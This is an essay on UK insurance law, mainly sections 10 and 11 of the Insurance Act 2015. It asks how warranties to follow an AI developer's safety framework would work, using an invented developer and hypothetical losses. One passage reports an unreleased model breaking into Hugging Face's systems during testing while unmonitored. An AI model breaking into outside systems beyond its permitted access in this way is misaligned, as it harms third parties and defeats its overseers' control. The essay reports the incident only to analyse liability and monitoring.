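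In *Woolfall & Rimmer v Moyle* (1942), an employer had told its insurers that its machinery was properly fenced. The insurers argued that this answer would be worthless to them unless it also covered the future. Lord Greene replied that it showed them what sort of person they were dealing with. A developer's answer that outside experts test its models similarly shows the insurer that the developer takes testing seriously, but an English court would probably not read it as a promise that the testing will continue.

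Lord Justice Saville also called a continuing warranty "a draconian term" and said that insurers who want one must ask for it clearly. A High Court judge quoted this in 2008, in *Pratt v Aigaion*, and added that any ambiguity counts against the insurer. So if "maintain" could refer either to the document or to the practices, the invented developer has a good argument that it refers to the practices. That reading would move its first breach from 1 April to 15 June.

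It would not help where the words are clear. D&S had promised to trade "continuously" on the declared terms "during the currency of this policy", and no court could read that as a statement about only the first day. Many sentences in safety frameworks are less clear. OpenAI's framework says "We do not deploy models" that reach its "High" level of capability until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. If an insurer only attached that page to a policy, a court could take the sentence as a description of how OpenAI works. An insurer that wants a promise for the whole year should add a clause in which the company undertakes to act that way.

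Halbreich advises companies to negotiate before signing. They can ask that a wrong answer about AI governance count against them only if it was material and they knew it was wrong, and that it never allow the insurer to cancel the whole policy.

### Why "reasonable precautions" can mean so little

Liability policies have long required the insured to take reasonable precautions against accidents. Read literally, this term would defeat the purpose of the insurance, because businesses are usually liable for failing to take reasonable care. The law firm Deneys describes a case about a school in which an Australian court said that requiring ordinary reasonable care would leave the liability cover without any content.

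English courts avoid this result by reading the term narrowly. In *Fraser v B N Furman (Productions) Ltd* (1967), the Court of Appeal held that "reasonable" means reasonable between the insured and the insurer, because the policy exists to cover the insured's own negligence. The insured need not guard against dangers it does not itself foresee. According to Fenchurch Law's *Reasonable precautions conditions*, later decisions confirm that the insured must have recognised the danger and ignored it, so carelessness is not enough for a breach. One driver met this test because he was "deliberately courting a danger".

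A 2026 incident at OpenAI shows how forgiving this test could be. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. If OpenAI had promised an insurer only to take reasonable precautions, that explanation would be close to a complete defence, unless internal records showed that someone had seen the danger and been overruled.

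The defence would be weaker a second time. OpenAI now requires monitoring of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for all its most capable models, even though this adds about 20% to the computing cost. If it dropped that monitoring to save money, it could hardly claim that it had not foreseen the danger.

A promise to take reasonable steps to follow version 3 of the safety framework is probably stricter than a promise to take reasonable precautions against harm. The first promise concerns particular procedures, so a court can enforce it without making the cover worthless. The third duty in *Lonham* was of this kind, and the Court of Appeal gave no sign that it would excuse D&S for being merely careless about its invoices.

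### Frameworks that allow their own exceptions

An insurance policy that names a version of a developer's safety framework still lets the developer relax its safeguards during the policy year if that version permits it. For example, OpenAI's framework says that OpenAI may lower its requirements in a risk area if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a system with dangerous capabilities in that area and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

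A developer that met all of these conditions would be complying with the named version while giving its insurer weaker protection than before. The conditions also concern the overall danger to the world, while the insurer's losses depend on claims against OpenAI. Suppose a rival's model would already help criminals to attack hospitals. If OpenAI then relaxed its own safeguards, the world might be no more dangerous, but some of the criminals would now use OpenAI's model, and the hospitals they attacked would sue OpenAI.

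The threshold for "severe harm" is also very high. OpenAI reserves the term for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or that cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The $80m loss from the hospital attack in the invented case is less than a thousandth of that amount. A developer could correctly conclude that dropping a safeguard would not affect the risk of severe harm, even if dropping it made an $80m loss much more likely.

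Other parts of the framework leave decisions to the company. OpenAI will have outsiders evaluate a model if it judges that the release warrants deeper testing and if such testing is "available and feasible". A warranty to comply with this text would therefore not guarantee the outside tests that the invented developer promised for every model. To prove a breach, an insurer would usually have to show that OpenAI skipped a step in its decision process, not just that it decided badly.

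Even strict rules can leave room for argument about whether a developer has breached them. If a model reaches the framework's "Critical" level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, described preliminary evidence that the company's Astra model might have reached that level for cyberattacks. OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September. These accounts don't show that OpenAI broke its framework. But if it had warranted compliance, an insurer could have asked whether the duty to halt began with the first evidence or with the formal rating,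 and whether pausing some of the work counted as a halt.

OpenAI also announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, which it said no longer fitted the systems it was building. The April 2025 version still appears to be the latest public one. It narrowed the original of December 2023, for example by dropping the risk that models could be used to manipulate people's opinions from the risks it covered. An insurer whose policy named the original could still have insisted on tests for that risk. But a policy that names one version does not include duties added later, so if the rewrite makes the monitoring of training compulsory, a policy that names the 2025 version would not require it.

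### What California requires when a framework changes

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers, defined partly by annual revenue of more than $500m, to comply with their published frameworks and review them at least once a year. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version within thirty days, with a justification. It may weaken the framework without anyone's permission. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1m for a violation.

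If the hypothetical developer is large enough for this part of the Act to apply, it would have until 1 May to publish version 4 and explain why it dropped the outside tests. It would then have to follow version 4, which does not require those tests, so it could release Model M on 15 June without them and still comply with this part of the Act. The Act lets a developer change its framework if it does so openly. But the insurer agreed to cover a business that followed version 3, and publishing an explanation does not change that contract.

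The published justification could also become evidence. If the developer wrote that the outside tests had never found anything its own staff had missed, it could argue that it saw no danger in dropping them. If it wrote that competitors were releasing models faster, the insurer would cite that in court to argue that the developer dropped the tests for commercial reasons.

A developer can also break the Act without breaching its insurance policy. If it published version 4 but took three months to add the justification, the attorney general could seek a penalty. But the developer would not have breached a policy that required compliance with the framework "as amended", unless the framework or another term of the policy also required it to obey the law.

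The policy also has to specify which document counts as the safety framework. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices meet the Californian Act and European rules. OpenAI (2026) described the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach, including internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. If only the newer document counts as the framework under the Act, OpenAI might be able to drop one of those extra practices without publishing a justification. An insurer relying on the Act to alert it to changes could then miss a change that mattered to it.

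## What happens to cover under the UK Insurance Act 2015 while a warranty is broken?

Under section 10 of the *Insurance Act 2015*, a UK insurer owes nothing for most losses that happen while the insured is in breach of a warranty, but its liability returns once the insured remedies the breach. Most of the Act took effect on 12 August 2016, according to the Law Commission's *Insurance Contract Law*. Under the earlier law, the invented developer would have lost its cover on the day of its first breach and could have done nothing to get it back.

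### The old rule of discharge

Under section 33(3) of the Marine Insurance Act 1906, a breach of warranty discharged the insurer from liability from the date of the breach, though the insurer still had to pay for earlier losses. Under section 34(2), the insured could not use as a defence the fact that it had remedied the breach before the loss. Courts applied the same rules outside marine insurance.

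The leading case is *Bank of Nova Scotia v Hellenic Mutual War Risks Association (Bermuda) Ltd*, a 1991 House of Lords decision known as *The Good Luck*, after the ship. According to the legal publisher i-law, the ship went to part of the Arabian Gulf in breach of a warranty, and Iraqi missiles hit it. The insurer, a mutual club, had promised to tell the owners' bank promptly if the club ceased to insure the ship. The club discovered the breach but did not tell the bank, which lent the owners more money believing the insurance would pay.

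The bank's case depended on whether the club had ceased to insure the ship at the moment of the breach. Lord Goff held that it had, because the insurer's discharge from liability was automatic and needed no decision by the insurer. The club was therefore liable to the bank for not telling it. He also held that the breach did not undo the contract from the start or, strictly speaking, end it, so the owners might still owe premium for cover they no longer had.

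Under this rule, if adopting version 4 was a breach, the invented insurer would not be liable for losses from 1 April. It would pay only Loss A, which is $20m of the year's $175m, and keep the whole $10m premium. If the first breach came on 15 June, it would also pay Loss B. In either case, restoring version 3 in September would not restore cover, and the developer would bear even a December loss from the fully tested Model K.

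### Why the rule changed

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, recommended in a joint report in July 2014 that a breach of warranty should no longer discharge the insurer from liability. They thought it unjust that an insurer could refuse a claim because of a breach that was unrelated to the loss or that the insured had already remedied. Insurers said they did not routinely refuse claims on these grounds, but this left policyholders dependent on their insurer's goodwill. Of the 42 people and organisations that responded on the question, 33 agreed that a breach should instead suspend the insurer's liability.

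Some judges had already found ways around the old rule. In *Kler Knitwear v Lombard*, a factory owner had warranted that its sprinklers would be inspected by a fixed date. The inspection was about 60 days late and showed that the sprinklers worked. A storm later damaged the factory. The policy called the term a warranty and barred claims "whether it increases the risk or not", but the judge held that the term only suspended cover until the inspection was done. In *Sugar Hut v Great Lakes*, another judge enforced similar terms as true warranties, and held that a nightclub's inadequate burglar alarm alone freed the insurers from paying for a fire. The Commissions preferred to write suspension into the statute rather than leave judges to stretch the wording of each policy.

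The Forum of Insurance Lawyers defended discharge, arguing that a company that promises to inspect its sprinklers and then doesn't is probably neglecting other precautions too. The Commissions replied that people and organisations are fallible, and often buy insurance to protect themselves against human error. That reply works well for a developer that finishes a test three days late, but less well for one whose board decides to stop using outside testers, since an insurer could reasonably wonder what else the board had dropped. In both cases, though, suspension gives the insured a reason to remedy the breach.

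### What section 10 provides

Section 10(1) abolishes the rule that a breach of warranty discharges the insurer, and section 10(7) deletes the matching parts of the 1906 Act. Under section 10(2), the insurer is not liable for a loss "occurring, or attributable to something happening," after the breach and before it is remedied. The legal scholar Song (2023) points out in *Causation or correlation* that section 10 does not require the breach to have had any bearing on the loss. Section 11 deals with that separately.

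Section 10(3) lists three situations in which a breach does not suspend cover:

- A change of circumstances means the warranty no longer applies. A promise to monitor agents, for example, would presumably lapse if the developer stopped running any.
- A later law makes compliance unlawful, as might happen if Parliament barred outsiders from handling models with dangerous biological knowledge.
- The insurer waives the breach.

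Competitive pressure fits none of these. If rivals release their models faster, the promise to test still applies, and the developer can still lawfully keep it.

Section 10(4) preserves the insurer's liability for losses "occurring, or attributable to something happening" before the breach, or after the breach is remedied, if it can be. Under subsections (5) and (6), the insured normally remedies a breach by ceasing to be in breach, but a missed deadline is remedied when the risk becomes "essentially the same as that originally contemplated by the parties".

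The contract continues while cover is suspended. Soyer, in *Risk Control Clauses in Insurance Law*, expects the insured will usually still owe the full premium unless the policy provides for a refund. For the invented developer, a suspension from 1 April to 1 September would last 153 days, which account for about $4.2m of its premium. The Act does not let the insurer cancel the policy for a breach of warranty, so an insurer that wants this right must include it in the contract.

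Section 9 limits how an insurer can obtain a warranty. Insurers used to have applicants declare that their answers formed the "basis of the contract", which turned every answer into a warranty. In *Dawsons v Bonnin* (1922), this let an insurer refuse all claims because a removal firm had given the wrong address for where it parked a lorry. Section 9 makes such clauses ineffective, and CMS's *Policy Terms* (2023), a law firm's guide, notes that the parties cannot contract out of it. An insurer can still write a specific warranty into the policy, as in *Lonham v Scotbeef*.

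### When a liability loss occurs

Under section 10, cover depends on the date of the loss, which is usually easy to find when a ship sinks or a factory burns down. But with liability insurance, the injured party and the insured suffer their losses at different times. The attack on the hospital network in Loss D happens on 10 August 2027, but the developer loses nothing until it has to pay. In English law, a liability insurer's duty to pay generally arises only when a judgment, arbitration award or settlement fixes the sum. For Loss D, that might not happen until 2029.

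If "loss" in section 10 means the developer's own loss, then Loss D occurs in 2029, long after the developer restored version 3. Section 10(2) still frees the insurer, because the 2029 judgment is attributable to an attack in August 2027. Without the word "attributable", the developer could drop a safeguard for the summer, restore it before any victim reached court, and recover the full $80m. According to the explanatory notes to the *Insurance Act 2015*, the word is meant to cover a loss that results from an event during the suspension but that the insured suffers only after the remedy.

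The word "attributable" can help the developer under section 10(4)(a). Suppose the developer settles with the client in Loss A in July 2027, while it is in breach. Its own loss occurs during the suspension, but that loss is attributable to the deletion of the client's data on 1 March, a month before the earliest possible breach, so the insurer still has to pay.

If "loss" instead means the harm to the injured party, the result doesn't change for either claim, because Loss A happened before the breach and Loss D happened during it.

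### Loss B: an old model fails during the breach

It is less clear whether the insurer must pay for Loss B, which occurred on 1 May when Model K deleted a second client's data, costing $10m. If the developer first broke its promise on 15 June, by releasing Model M, Loss B came before the breach and the insurer pays. If it broke the promise on 1 April, by replacing version 3, two parts of section 10 seem to conflict. The loss occurred during the breach, so section 10(2) removes the insurer's liability. But Model K was already on the market when the breach began, and under section 10(4), subsection (2) "does not affect" liability for losses attributable to something that happened before the breach.

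The developer would rely on the literal words and say that the loss is attributable to the release of Model K in January, or to a fault the model already had. It could add that if the insurer may refuse a November loss by tracing it back to August, the developer should be able to recover a May loss by tracing it back to January.

The insurer would reply that section 10(4)(a) only preserves claims for harm that happened before the breach. The report by the Commissions describes the clause as making the insurer liable for losses "occurring before the breach of warranty", and adds that the reform did not change the law on this point. An earlier paper on the draft clauses, by the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission (2014), and CMS both describe it in the same way. None of these sources covers a loss that occurs during a breach but has an earlier cause. The insurer's reading also still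 gives the word "attributable" an effect, because the word would protect the developer if the developer settled Loss A in July.

On the developer's reading, the suspension would also remove very little cover. In May, nearly all of a developer's business comes from models it released before April. If an earlier release were enough to preserve cover, a breach would suspend cover only for new models and new faults. Parliament dealt with irrelevant breaches in section 11, which requires the insured to prove that its breach could not have increased the risk of the loss. It would be odd if section 10(4) gave the insured much of the same protection without that proof.

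No reported decision appears to address this point. The insurer's reading seems more likely to succeed, although the developer's fits the literal words of section 10(4)(a) better. Even if a court accepted the developer's reading, the developer would probably have to show what happened before April. An engineer's finding that Model K had the fault when it was released would help, but a finding that an update in late April introduced the fault would defeat the argument. The developer may do better under section 11, since Model K had passed every test that version 3 required.

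### Loss E: an attack after the repair

Loss E occurred on 1 November, when an attacker used access gained in August to cause $50m of harm. If the developer remedied its breach on 1 September, the loss occurred after the remedy, but the attacker gained access during the breach.

The Commissions gave two examples of this kind. In the first, taken from Soyer, a ship enters a war zone in breach of warranty, suffers propeller damage, and is lost after leaving. In the second, the owner of fine wine has promised to store it on its side in a cool cellar but at first keeps it upright in a warm room. The corks dry out, and the wine spoils after the owner starts storing it as promised. The insurer owes nothing in either case. The access gained in August resembles the dried corks because it was a lasting weakness that began during the breach.

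Their contrasting example is a ship that takes a forbidden shortcut through a strait, perhaps one with pirates. It comes out unharmed and two days early, then meets a storm that it would have missed on the permitted route. The insurer still pays, because the ship is no riskier after the shortcut than before it. Similarly, skipping the outside tests might have let the developer launch Model M several weeks early and attract more customers by November. If one of those extra customers then planned and carried out an attack, with no access left over from the summer, the insurer would probably have to pay.

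Soyer thinks the insurer probably has to prove that the loss is linked to the period of breach. He imagines a car whose owner races it one Sunday in breach of warranty, and whose engine fails the following week. To refuse the claim, the insurer has to show that something that happened during the race, such as excessive pressure on the engine, led to the failure. For Loss E, the insurer would need evidence, perhaps from login records, that the attacker gained access in August and used it in November. Under section 10, it would not need to show that outside tests would have prevented the attack.

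The developer might still dispute the meaning of "attributable", which the Act does not define. If the victim had discovered the intrusion in September but left the access open, the developer could argue that the November loss was attributable to that failure instead.

Loss E occurred after the remedy, so the developer could also rely on a literal reading of section 10(4)(b), which preserves liability for losses "occurring" after that point. But on that reading, no insurer would ever escape liability because of the word "attributable" in section 10(2), which contradicts the explanatory notes. Section 10(4) therefore cannot simply override section 10(2), which also weakens the developer's literal argument about Loss B.

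The table sets out the possible readings, assuming that the breach lasted from 1 April to 1 September and leaving section 11 aside.

| Reading of section 10(4) | Loss B ($10m) | Loss E ($50m) |
|---|---|---|
| It confirms the limits of section 10(2) and adds nothing | Insurer refuses | Insurer refuses |
| It dates each loss by the event that led to it | Insurer pays | Insurer refuses |
| It overrides section 10(2) | Insurer pays | Insurer pays |

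Section 10 may therefore help the developer little in 2027. Losses C and D occurred during the breach, and Loss E began during it, so the insurer can refuse all three under this section, just as it could under the old rule. Restoring version 3 mainly gives the developer cover for losses that begin after 1 September.

### How a developer can remedy a weakened practice

Readopting a document is the easiest remedy. If the developer promised to keep version 3 in force, it ceases to be in breach on the day it brings version 3 back, which is all section 10(5)(b) requires.

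A promise to comply with version 3 also requires a change in conduct. The Commissions discussed *Murray v Scottish Automobile*, an old Scottish case in which a car insured for private use but hired out almost constantly was destroyed in a garage overnight, between hirings. The Commissions thought the owner would still have been in breach under the new rule, because parking the car overnight was part of the hire business. A developer that switched its agent monitoring back on for an audit, intending to switch it off again afterwards, would probably still be in breach too.

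The missing tests raise a different problem, because a test in September cannot fulfil a promise to test before a release in June. Section 10(6) covers promises to do something "by an ascertainable time", and the release date seems to qualify even though the contract names no calendar date. The Commissions took this approach to *De Hahn v Hartley*, in which a ship sailed with fewer crew than promised. Although the departure could not be undone, they thought that under the new rule the ship's cover would begin once the extra sailors came aboard. Similarly, if an owner has to inspect a fire alarm every 30 days and does so on day 40, cover stops for ten days and then returns.

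The explanatory notes to the *Insurance Act 2015* suggest that late compliance is enough to end the breach. But the Act itself also requires the risk to become essentially the same as the one the parties first had in mind. If the September tests find nothing alarming in Model M, the insurer is back to the risk it priced, and the breach ends when the tests are finished. If they show that Model M is very good at breaking into hospital networks, and the developer keeps selling it unchanged, the insurer could argue that it never agreed to cover a model like this, even though the tests have been done. The Commissions suggested that courts should ask whether the late action still achieves the warranty's purpose. Testing before release lets a developer fix a danger before anyone can exploit it, and a late test followed by no action does not achieve this.

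The purpose may be impossible to achieve if the developer has published Model M's weights. A developer can withdraw a model from its own servers or add filters, but it cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. The Commissions gave confidentiality as an example of a promise that nobody can repair once it is broken. In another version of their wine example, the owner misses a deadline for moving the bottles to the cellar, and the corks are damaged by the time he moves them. The breach remains because the insurer never agreed to cover damaged wine.

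Publishing the weights does not by itself rule out a remedy. If the insurer had agreed to cover models with public weights, and late tests show that Model M is harmless, the risk may be essentially the one the insurer accepted. If the tests reveal a danger that the developer would have removed before release, the breach is probably beyond remedy, because no later fix will reach the published copies. The Act provides for breaches that cannot be remedied but does not define them, so its wording does not settle whether late tests can remedy the breach or whether publishing the weights puts it beyond remedy. If a breach cannot be remedied, cover stays suspended for the rest of the policy, which is close to the old rule of discharge.

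A false warranty about the first day of the policy usually can't be remedied either. Suppose the developer warrants on 1 January that outside experts have tested every model on offer, and later finds that one minor model had not been tested. According to Soyer, cover under such a policy would never begin, and the insurer would have to return the premium unless there was fraud or illegality. A developer with dozens of models would take less risk by promising to test future releases than by warranting that all its existing models have been tested.

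### Terms that section 10 does not cover

Section 10 applies only to warranties. If a term is a condition precedent but not also a warranty, the Act does not suspend cover during a breach and restore it afterwards.

Suppose the invented policy had instead made outside test results before release a condition precedent to each claim. The insurer would have to pay Loss B, because Model K had its results in January, but claims about Model M would fail for as long as the policy lasted. Testing Model M in September would make no difference, even to a claim for an attack that began in December. To recover for Model M, the developer would have to rely on section 11 or find an ambiguity in the clause.

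The Commissions accepted that business insurers might use terms with harsher effects than a warranty if they spelled out those effects clearly. They expected courts to treat an ambiguous term as a warranty, so that a breach would only suspend the cover. Policyholders' lawyers may now sometimes have to argue that a term is a warranty, whereas before the Act they usually argued that it was not.

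## Can a UK insurer refuse a loss that the breach did not cause?

Loss C in the invented case is a $15m copyright claim over the outputs of Model M, which the developer had released without outside tests five weeks earlier. Those tests would have looked for biological and cyber dangers, not for copied text. Under section 10 of the *Insurance Act 2015*, the insurer can refuse the claim because it arose while the breach had suspended the cover, unless the developer shows under section 11 that the breach could not have made this loss more likely.

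The developer could probably show that for Loss C. The insurer might still avoid paying if a court looks at everything the developer promised and not just the part it broke, if the promise defines the risk as a whole, or if the policy validly contracts out of section 11.

### What the insured has to prove

Section 11 covers a term if complying with it would tend to reduce the risk of a particular kind of loss, or of loss at a particular place or time. A promise to fit a burglar alarm, for example, concerns one kind of loss, theft. For an AI developer, a promise to test for cyber dangers would also concern a kind of loss, while a promise never to let agents work unsupervised at night would concern loss at a particular time.

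According to the explanatory notes to the *Insurance Act 2015*, section 11 can apply to conditions precedent and exclusions as well as warranties, which makes it wider than section 10. A developer that did not meet a condition precedent about testing could therefore still rely on section 11 for a loss unrelated to the testing.

Section 11 does not cover terms that have no bearing on the risk of loss. The Law Commissions gave the example of terms about paying the premium. A duty to tell the insurer about every change to the safety framework might also fall outside section 11, since telling the insurer does not in itself make an accident less likely. If so, a developer that forgot to send the notice could not use section 11 to argue that its lapse was harmless.

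Where section 11 covers a term, the insured has to show that its breach "could not have increased the risk" of the loss that happened, judged "in the circumstances in which it occurred". The explanatory notes describe a property owner who fits the wrong kind of window lock and then suffers a flood. The owner should be able to show that the lock could not have made the flood more likely, so the insurer should pay.

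The "could not" standard is hard to meet when the loss is closer to the purpose of the term. The notes add that an insurer can refuse a loss even if the breach did not cause or contribute to it. Song quotes an example from the Commissions in which a driver warrants that a car will be roadworthy, but one headlight is broken. The insurer does not have to pay if the car skids on black ice in the dark, because the broken headlight could have contributed, but it does have to pay if the car hits a truck in broad daylight.

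The insurer can refuse the claim if the driver might have seen the ice with two working headlights. Nobody has to prove that the driver would have seen it. Loss D, the attack on the hospital network, seems similar to the drive in the dark, because the attacker used a model that had not been given its cyber tests.

### Correlation or causation?

Lawyers disagree about what sort of connection between a breach and a loss should let the insurer refuse to pay. The Commissions proposed a causal test in 2007 but later dropped it, because some facts help an insurer predict losses without causing them. For example, an employee's old convictions do not cause new thefts, but an insurer would want to know about them. The Commissions described their eventual test as whether compliance "might usually be thought to reduce the chances" of that type of loss. On the widest reading, a statistical correlation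 between the breach and the type of loss would be enough.

Song argues that correlation alone is too weak. Suppose a shop owner promises to install a burglar alarm, does not do so, and loses the shop in a fire that no burglar started. Cautious people may be more likely both to buy alarms and to guard against fire, so an insurer might find that shops without alarms burn down more often. The missing alarm would then predict fires without causing them. Insurers routinely use such proxies to set premiums, but Song thinks a court should not use them to decide who bears a loss.

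Song would instead require general causal relevance, meaning that the breach must be of a type that can help to bring about that type of loss. The insurer would not have to show that the breach contributed to the particular loss, just as we can say that smoking causes lung cancer without knowing why a particular smoker fell ill. The actual circumstances would still narrow the insurer's defence. Failing to employ a night-watchman generally makes theft more likely, but that breach does not matter if the theft happened in the afternoon.

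Merkin and Gürses think the Act gives causation a larger role. Song reports their argument that a court cannot consider "the circumstances in which it occurred" without asking why the loss happened. This is a natural reading of those words, but it is hard to reconcile with the explanatory notes, which say that a breach need not have contributed to the loss.

Song's test fits the official examples best. An owner who neglects the window locks may well neglect the drains too, so an insurer could plausibly find a correlation between bad locks and flood damage. According to the notes, the insurer should still pay for the flood. Under a pure correlation test, whether it had to pay would depend on its statistics.

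### Applying the test to Loss C

On Loss C, the developer can argue that skipping the tests for biological and cyber dangers does not make the model any more likely to reproduce a protected novel. In those tests, experts check whether the model could help someone make a weapon or break into a network.

The insurer could argue that developers who drop outside tests also tend to take less care over where their training data comes from. That may well be true, but it is the same argument as the one about burglar alarms and fire, and it fails Song's test. If a court accepted correlation alone, the insurer would have a better chance but would need data that probably does not exist yet. However, the insured has the burden of proof, so a court that took the widest view might ask the developer to disprove the correlation.

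A more practical argument is that the testers might have noticed the copying by accident. A tester who asked the model for laboratory instructions could have seen it repeat pages of a textbook word for word. The developer would want evidence of what the outside testers normally record and report. If their previous reports had included a section on memorised text, the developer's case would be weak, because the missing test could have led it to fix the problem before release.

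The insurer could also describe the breach as releasing a model that the developer had promised to hold back, not just as failing to commission some tests. If the tests would have taken six weeks from 15 June, a developer that kept its promise would not have released Model M until 27 July, a week after the copyright claim arose. On this view, the breach increased the risk of a claim on 20 July, because without it there would have been no outputs to complain about.

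This argument is too broad. Almost any forbidden activity puts the insured somewhere it would not otherwise have been, so the insurer could use it to refuse losses that had nothing to do with the purpose of the term. Song describes a New Zealand case, *New Zealand Insurance Co Ltd v Harris*, about a tractor that burned while hired out, a use the policy excluded. The Court of Appeal warned that a simplistic "but for" approach would deprive the New Zealand statute of much of its effect. That statute uses a contribute-to-loss test, so the decision is only a guide in England. The Commissions took a similar view of the ship that took a forbidden shortcut and so met a storm it would otherwise have missed, though they were discussing section 10.

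The developer's position is even better if Model M would have passed the tests without any changes to it. The same model would have produced the same outputs a few weeks later, and the copyright owner would probably have brought the same claim. The insurer should have to pay Loss C if section 11 applies and the court considers only the tests that the developer skipped.

### The uncertified pipeline

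A court might consider the whole term that the insured broke, not just the skipped tests. Mrs Justice Dias did this in *MOK Petro Energy FZC v Argo (No 604) Limited & Ors* (2024), the first English judgment to consider how section 11 works. MOK, an oil trader, had taken out $7.5m of insurance on a cargo of petrol mixed with methanol for a voyage from Oman to Yemen. Water got into the cargo during loading, the mixture separated into layers, and the Yemeni authorities refused to let the cargo in.

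The policy contained a warranty that a surveyor would carry out a survey at the port, including "inspection/certification" of the cleanliness of the ship's tanks and of the pipelines between ship and shore. The surveyor did inspect the pipelines. He opened the drain valves at the lowest point to look for residues, and tapped the pipes to listen for a hollow sound. His firm also asked the terminal what the pipes had carried before. Dias accepted that this was an adequate inspection.

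But the firm had certified only the ship's tanks. It did not issue a certificate for the pipelines until March 2023, nearly six years after the loading and long after the lawsuit began. The judge held that the warranty required both an inspection and a certificate, and that MOK was in breach because the certificate had not arrived within a reasonable time. She said the insurers could rely on any breach, "no matter how technical the argument might be".

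MOK argued that the missing certificate could not have let water into the cargo. The judge replied that section 11 "is directed at the effect of compliance with the entire term", even where an insured can break the term in several ways. Complying with the whole survey warranty could have reduced the risk of contamination, so failing to comply could have increased it. The insurers would therefore have been free to refuse the claim.

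Her view on this point does not bind later courts, because MOK had already lost by failing to show that the cargo met the contract specification before the water got in. Her reasoning also has a gap. She had no evidence of when the certificate was due, so she could not tell whether the loss came before or after the breach. She acknowledged that the insurers would have been liable if the loss came first, but still concluded that the claim would have failed for breach of warranty.

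Insurers' lawyers welcomed the result. In *Warranties work*, Kennedys wrote that the judge had "robustly upheld" the insurers' right to reject a claim for a merely technical breach. HFW, which acted for MOK, wrote in *Court gives pause for thought on issues of damage* that the case leaves open questions that should concern policyholders.

The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points to a sentence in the explanatory notes, not quoted by the judge, under which a breach should not free the insurer from paying unless it "could potentially have had some bearing" on how likely the actual loss was. A missing document about a clean pipeline had no such bearing, particularly since the insurers did not seriously dispute that much of the water had probably come from the ship's tanks, which the surveyor had certified.

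The judge relied instead on the note that rejects the need for a direct causal link. But that note concerns how strong the link must be, not whether a court should compare the loss with the insured's actual breach or with every breach it might have committed. The wording of the Act gives some support to both readings. Section 11(1) refers to what compliance with the term would tend to do, which suggests looking at the whole term. Section 11(3) refers to "the non-compliance" and the actual circumstances of the loss, which better supports looking at the actual breach.

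The whole-term reading has some merit, because without it an insured that skipped one of ten tests could argue that only that test mattered, then that only one question in it mattered, and so on. A court would then have to decide how finely to divide each promise. But courts already do this. The Court of Appeal separated the duties under a single heading in *Lonham v Scotbeef*, and Dias herself called certification "an independent and discrete part of the warranty" when she decided that MOK had broken the warranty.

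Even if certification had been treated as a separate term, MOK might still have lost. The judge thought a certificate had only evidential value, so the insurers could have argued that a promise to obtain one does not tend to reduce any loss and therefore falls outside section 11. MOK's better answer would have been that surveyors work more carefully when they have to sign a certificate, so the promise does tend to reduce contamination, but that breaking it made no difference here because the surveyor had inspected the pipes properly.

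### Decisions since *MOK*

No later English court appears to have accepted or rejected the whole-term reading. In *Lonham v Scotbeef*, the Court of Appeal noted that section 11 did not apply to the facts, according to Mondaq's *Breach of warranty and condition precedent means no liability for insurer*.

The closest thing to a later ruling is the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6130929*, an early 2026 decision about a charity whose empty building burned down in an arson attack. The policy required the charity to inspect the building every week, seal the letterbox and clear away papers and other combustible material. The insurer, Arch, relied on *MOK* and argued that it could refuse the claim even if the breaches had not caused the fire.

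The ombudsman made no firm finding about the weekly inspections, but found that the charity had broken two other conditions by leaving the letterbox unsealed and letting post pile up. She held that both conditions were meant to reduce risks such as arson, and that breaking them had probably made this kind of fire more likely. She therefore let Arch refuse the claim without having to prove that the intruders had used the letterbox or set fire to the post.

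An ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable in a particular complaint and does not set a precedent. Her decision is still a useful contrast with *MOK*, because she found for the insurer without blaming the charity for conditions it had not clearly broken. Her conclusion about the letterbox is less convincing, because she accepted that the intruders had got in another way. That makes the unsealed letterbox look rather like the broken headlight in daylight. The piles of paper are a better ground for refusal, since they could have fed a fire however the arsonists entered.

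### Why a promise to follow the whole framework helps the insurer

The whole-term reading matters a great deal to an AI developer that promises to "maintain and comply with" an entire safety framework. Version 3 requires outside tests and monitoring of agents, and the hypothetical developer drops only the tests.

Loss B, the client data that Model K deleted on 1 May, shows the effect, assuming that the developer was in breach from 1 April and that section 10 suspended cover for this loss. K had passed all its tests in January, so abandoning the tests for future models could not have made K more dangerous. If the court considers only the actual breach, the developer wins under section 11. On the approach in *MOK*, however, the insurer can point out that version 3 also requires monitoring, which plainly tends to stop agents from deleting data. The insurer could then rely on the monitoring requirement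 to refuse Loss B, even though the developer had kept the monitoring in place throughout. The monitoring corresponds to the inspected pipeline in *MOK*, and the dropped tests to the missing certificate.

For Loss C, the whole-term reading helps the insurer only if something in version 3 reduces copyright risk. The tests and monitoring probably do not, unless the monitors also look for copied text. If version 3 included a check for copied text, the insurer could refuse Loss C even if the developer had run that check on Model M and the model had passed.

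| How the policy states the promise | Loss B: Model K deletes data | Loss C: copyright claim over Model M |
|---|---|---|
| Separate terms for testing and monitoring | Insurer pays, since the developer has broken neither term by 1 May | Insurer probably pays |
| One promise to follow version 3, and the court considers only the actual breach | Insurer pays | Insurer probably pays |
| The same promise, and the court follows *MOK* | Insurer refuses | Insurer probably pays |
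| The same promise, but version 3 also requires a check for copied text, and the court follows *MOK* | Insurer refuses | Insurer refuses, even if the developer ran the check |

Every safeguard the developer adds to its framework therefore widens the range of losses that a small breach could leave uninsured. In this respect, a cautious developer with a long, detailed framework would be worse off than one with a short framework. Making each safeguard a separate promise avoids most of the problem, because a court then compares each loss only with the safeguard the developer dropped.

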